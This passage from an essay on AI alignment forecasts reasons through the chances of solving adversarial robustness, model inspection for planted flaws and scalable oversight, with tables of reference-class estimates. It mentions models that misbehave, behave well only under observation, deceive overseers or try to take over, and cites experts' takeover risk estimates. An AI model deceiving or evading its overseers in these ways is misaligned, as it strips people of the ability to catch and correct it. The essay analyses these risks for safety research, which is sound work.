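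The story is poor evidence. *Failures in technology forecasting?* points out that the only source is Wright's own account, given seven years later. He may have misremembered, embellished the story, or made the forecast in a moment of frustration. The physicist Enrico Fermi is another common example, because in 1939 he called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" and then produced one in 1942. But when a colleague asked what he meant, Fermi said 10%, and a 10% forecast is not wrong just because the event happens. Anyone looking for bad forecasts by experts will find a few, even if experts are usually right.

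Wright made a better-documented forecast in a letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, where he still believed that anybody else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He also recalled that three aviators in France had expected someone there to surpass the Wrights within three months. Two years had passed since then, so their error ratio had reached 8. Wright probably erred in the opposite direction, with a ratio below 1, since Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in 1909, although the French had learned from reports of the Wrights' gliders.

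Even if the argument is right, it gives no reason for optimism. Suppose a base rate implies a 30% chance that an alignment problem will be solved within ten years. If researchers are equally likely to feel stuck whether the solution is less or more than ten years away, learning that they feel stuck leaves the chance at 30%. If they are one and a half times as likely to feel stuck when the solution is more than ten years away, the chance falls to 22%. *Overconfident Pessimism* rightly concludes that ignorance should widen a forecast in both directions.

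A comment on that post makes a more useful suggestion, that a problem is probably far off if the easier problems on the way to it also look far off. Adversarial robustness looks far off by this test, because after 13 years nobody can make a network reliable even on tiny photographs in ten categories. But the test can mislead, since the commenter's example was the Riemann hypothesis, which has now been proved with AI.

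### The case that alignment needs new ideas

Evan Hubinger uses a scale by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, that compares the difficulty of alignment with that of building a steam engine, the Apollo programme and solving P versus NP. Hubinger thinks alignment could easily be as hard as Apollo. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, but says it could be close.

His main reason is that developers have only had to solve the easy version so far. They can read what a model did, decide whether it was acceptable, and train the model accordingly. When models do things too complicated for people to follow, nobody will have the right answers to train them on. The misbehaving models of 2025 were also easy to catch, since they often wrote that they were going to misbehave.

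Hubinger is most worried about training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because gaining money and influence helps with almost any such task. In early 2024 he estimated a 20–25% chance that this would cause a catastrophic problem. By November 2025 companies had done little training of this kind, so their models' good behaviour provided almost no evidence about its risks.

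Leike agrees that current work is alignment "on easy mode". Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to oversee models on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear-cut right answer. It made little progress and doesn't really know why. Because this comes from an optimist, it is some of the best evidence for the pessimists' view.

If alignment needs ideas that nobody has had, famous conjectures are the closest reference class with good data, though an imperfect one. A conjecture has an exact statement, and a proof settles it. Yudkowsky compares AI developers to alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but no theory to predict what a new one would do. A field in that state must first work out what to ask, so a 6% chance may be too high. It may also be too low, because generations of mathematicians have already failed to settle famous conjectures, while most alignment problems are new.

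Olah's scale also measures difficulty rather than time. The first Moon landing came eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, but about 400,000 people worked on Apollo at its peak. An equally hard problem could take far longer with a few thousand people. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the existential risk from misaligned AI is "very elastic to how much people try". He estimates that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce it to 7%.

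### Only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, think asking how many years alignment needs is the wrong question. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), they say that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough, but that without retries people would very likely settle on a wrong answer even after three hundred. Astronomers believed for centuries that the Sun went around the Earth, and changed their minds only when observations forced them to. With superintelligence, the observation that exposes the mistake could also kill everyone.

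Yudkowsky gives the full argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Developers can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to kill everybody. What they learn must then hold, without having been tested, for a system that is strong enough to do so and may know it. You can't learn whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile.

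His examples include two spacecraft. NASA designed the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could correct its software from Earth, but in 1982 an update overwrote the program that pointed its antenna, and NASA never regained contact. NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapour had leaked and built up during 11 months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth had reproduced. NASA understood the physics of its spacecraft far better than anyone understands what goes on inside an AI model.

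In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time by rehearsing under similar conditions with less at stake. Two months before the first Moon landing, for example, Apollo 10 took a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. Developers can likewise learn from failures that don't kill everyone, such as when they catch an AI system trying to take over. Carlsmith also thinks we should try to ensure that no single AI system could ever take over, though many systems acting together would be harder to guard against.

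The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn from experiments on weaker systems, but doubts that they can learn enough. A commenter on *Irretrievability* calls this a quantitative disagreement about how much of the learning will transfer, and historical analogies can't settle it. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* adds that even with gradual progress, there would still be a difference between failures people can learn from and one that kills them. In its review of the book, Lawfare objects that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how hard alignment is. That objection is fair, because having only one attempt makes a mistake more serious but not more likely.

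We can include this argument in an estimate by taking the chance that researchers have a candidate solution by a given date and multiplying it by the chance that the solution works the first time. If each candidate has a 50% chance of working, ten independent attempts would almost certainly produce a success, but researchers who get only one attempt have a 50% chance. Extra years improve the chance of success on the first attempt only if rehearsals are realistic.

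### Three questions that decide the class

The disagreements are about whether researchers have a test they agree on, whether they can detect failures and survive them, and whether AI can do much of the work. The answers differ between the three problems.

| Problem | Agreed test? | Visible and survivable failures? | Does AI labour help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting adversarial inputs | Yes for images, partly for jailbreaks | Mostly, so far | Yes, but it helps attackers too |
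| Inspecting a model | Yes, if researchers plant the flaws | Planted flaws only | Yes, for searching |
| Overseeing more capable AI | Only where someone knows the answer | Possibly neither | Only if people can check its research |

AI labour matters most for oversight, where it is also hardest to rely on. Leike suggests making up for an AI's poor research judgment by having it try many things, keeping the interesting results and replicating them. One reader objected that science corrects its errors because different groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Replication by the same model would not catch these shared mistakes. People who use AI to solve oversight also have to oversee that AI, so they need part of the solution before they start.

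### The calculations

The table gives the chance of a solution within ten years of December 2026. The conjecture row uses AI Impacts' half-life of 117 years. The age row assumes that a problem has an even chance of staying open for as long again as it already has. The two effort rows assume that yearly effort grows by roughly 10% (lower figure) or 20% (higher figure). The last row also assumes that we expected from the start that the problem would be hard, and that an even chance of solving it requires nine times the effort made so far.

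| | Adversarial inputs | Inspecting a model | Overseeing more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | December 2013 | 2014 | June 2016 |
| Years open | 13 | about 12 | 10.5 |
| Famous conjecture | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Age alone | 43% | 45% | 49% |
| Growing effort | 63–86% | 63–86% | 63–86% |
| Growing effort, hard problem | 15–39% | 15–39% | 15–39% |

The columns are almost identical because these rules use only the age of a problem and the growth of its field. Anything else we know can affect the estimates only through the end point and the weight we give each row.

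**Adversarial inputs.** The start date is the publication of the paper on altered photographs. A suitable end point is when experts who know a leading language model's defences have spent 1,000 hours on it without finding a general jailbreak, and nobody finds one in the following year. The choice of row matters most, changing the answer by a factor of 14. The start date matters less. On age alone, counting from the automated attacks on chatbots in July 2023 gives 75%, and counting from the spammers of about 2004 gives 31%.

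We can extrapolate progress toward a narrower goal, which is to reach the estimated human level on the standard test with small photographs. The best network of 2024 was 16 points short. At the pace of the previous three and a half years, the gap would close in 2031. Progress had been slowing, so 2031 is probably too early. Reaching human level on this test also would not stop jailbreaks.

**Inspecting a model.** The end point is a blind test in which one team plants 100 hidden flaws in a leading model, and another team's tools find at least 90 with no more than 10 false alarms. The estimate depends most on the choice of end point. Planted flaws give researchers something to practise on, and AI agents have already had some success at finding them. Hubinger adds that a more capable model can get better at behaving well under observation without getting better at hiding its thoughts. If the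 end point were a complete account of how a model works, the growing-effort rows would no longer apply, because two of the largest teams have stopped making that their main aim. A forecaster would then have little reason to estimate far above 6%.

**Overseeing more capable AI.** In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley listed "scalable oversight" among the concrete problems of AI safety. The problem could count as solved when people with AI assistance catch at least 95 of 100 serious errors or deceptions by a model clearly more capable than they are. The tasks should include fuzzy ones, and only the experimenters should know the answers.

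Researchers already have a related measure, called performance gap recovered. Suppose a weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right, and a strong model gets 90% after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 81% after training on the weak supervisor's answers, it has recovered 21 of the 30 points in the gap, or 70%.

The age-only estimate for oversight depends heavily on the start date. It is 75% counting from OpenAI's Superalignment announcement in 2023, but 13% counting from 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines too fast for people to correct. AI labour can change the estimates even more. If AI doubles the speed of research, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the estimate in the conjecture row rises from 6% to 11%. If AI speeds up oversight research fiftyfold, as it seems to have sped up work on famous mathematical problems, that estimate rises to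 95%.

### Combining the rows

The weights below are judgments, and readers can replace them with their own. Each estimate is the sum of the weights multiplied by the matching chances in the previous table, using the midpoint of any range. For adversarial inputs, the estimate is 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 43 + 0.2 × 74.5 + 0.4 × 27, or about 32%.

| Weight given to | Adversarial inputs | Inspecting a model | Overseeing more capable AI |
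|---|---|---|---|
| Famous conjecture | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Age alone | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Growing effort | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Growing effort, hard problem | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| **Chance of a solution by December 2028** | **8%** | **13%** | **6%** |
| **Chance of a solution by December 2036** | **32%** | **44%** | **23%** |

Age alone gets little weight for all three problems because it is too optimistic about young problems. Adversarial robustness has a good test, but progress has been slow despite thousands of papers, so most of its weight goes to the two rows for hard problems. Inspection gets the most weight on growing effort because researchers can plant flaws and learn from their failures. Oversight gets the most weight on conjectures because its hard version lacks right answers and has seen little progress.

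The ranges are wide. Someone who gives 80% weight to conjectures and 20% to growing effort with a hard problem gets a 10% probability for all three problems by 2036, while someone who gives 70% to growing effort and 30% to age alone gets about two-thirds for each. No evidence available in December 2026 rules out either set of weights.

The weights in the table give median forecasts of about 2045 for adversarial inputs, 2039 for inspection and 2057 for oversight. These dates are less reliable than the ten-year chances, partly because they assume effort keeps growing for decades. Moving 10 points of weight from the last row to conjectures lowers the ten-year chance for oversight by only two points but delays its median by 12 years.

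The 2028 figures may matter more than the 2036 ones. Irving thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will decide whether humanity survives superhuman AI. Christiano told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. If they are right, researchers will probably not solve any given one of these problems in time unless someone slows AI development.

The chance of having all three solutions by 2036 is about 3% if the problems are independent, and at most 23% if the same advances would solve them all. Developers may not need all three to make AI safe, since good inspection could make up for weaker oversight. The oversight estimate is only for passing a test that people can fail and repeat. If a method that passes has a 50% chance of working on a superintelligence the first time, the 23% falls to 12%. Yudkowsky would choose a much lower number than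 50%.

### How such an estimate goes wrong

Some mistakes make an estimate too short, others can push it either way, and it helps to know which.

- If people move the end point after making the forecast, the error can have either sign. A company with a deadline has a reason to lower the standard, which makes a problem look solved too early. Critics who raise the standard after each success make the forecast look too short.
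- A forecaster who picks the reference class to fit a conclusion will err in the direction of that conclusion. Writing down the weights before doing the arithmetic makes this harder.
- Leaving out open cases makes the estimate too short. A class made up of chess, Go and protein structure contains only solved problems, and needs fusion power and other unfinished projects to balance it.
- Counting AI labour twice also makes the estimate too short. If the assumed growth in effort already includes work by AI, the forecaster should not double the rate again.
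- A single number without a range has no particular sign, but it hides how much depends on judgment. Someone who reads only "23%" for oversight won't know that other defensible weights give 10% or 67%.

### What should change the estimate in 2027

One more year without a solution should hardly change the estimates. It lowers the age-only estimate for oversight from 49% to 47%. OpenAI will probably miss its July 2027 goal under any of the views above.

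For adversarial inputs, the most useful result would be a model that withstands 1,000 hours of expert attack. If that happens, a forecaster could move the weight on conjectures to growing effort, which raises the ten-year chance from 32% to 52%. If experts keep breaking every new defence within hours, the forecaster could instead move the weight on growing effort to conjectures, which lowers the chance to 18%.

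Someone could run the test with 100 planted flaws during 2027. A score above 70 would justify moving all the weight on conjectures in the inspection estimate to growing effort, which would make the estimate 57%. A score below 30 would justify moving half the weight on growing effort to conjectures, which would make it 30%.

For oversight, forecasters should watch whether people can check alignment research done by AI. Experimenters could test this by planting serious errors in AI-written studies of fuzzy questions and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers caught nearly all of them and the research was moving as fast as mathematics did in 2026, the estimate in the conjecture row would rise to 95% and the combined estimate to 68%. If reviewers missed most of them, forecasters should not count on any speed-up from AI, however many studies it produces.
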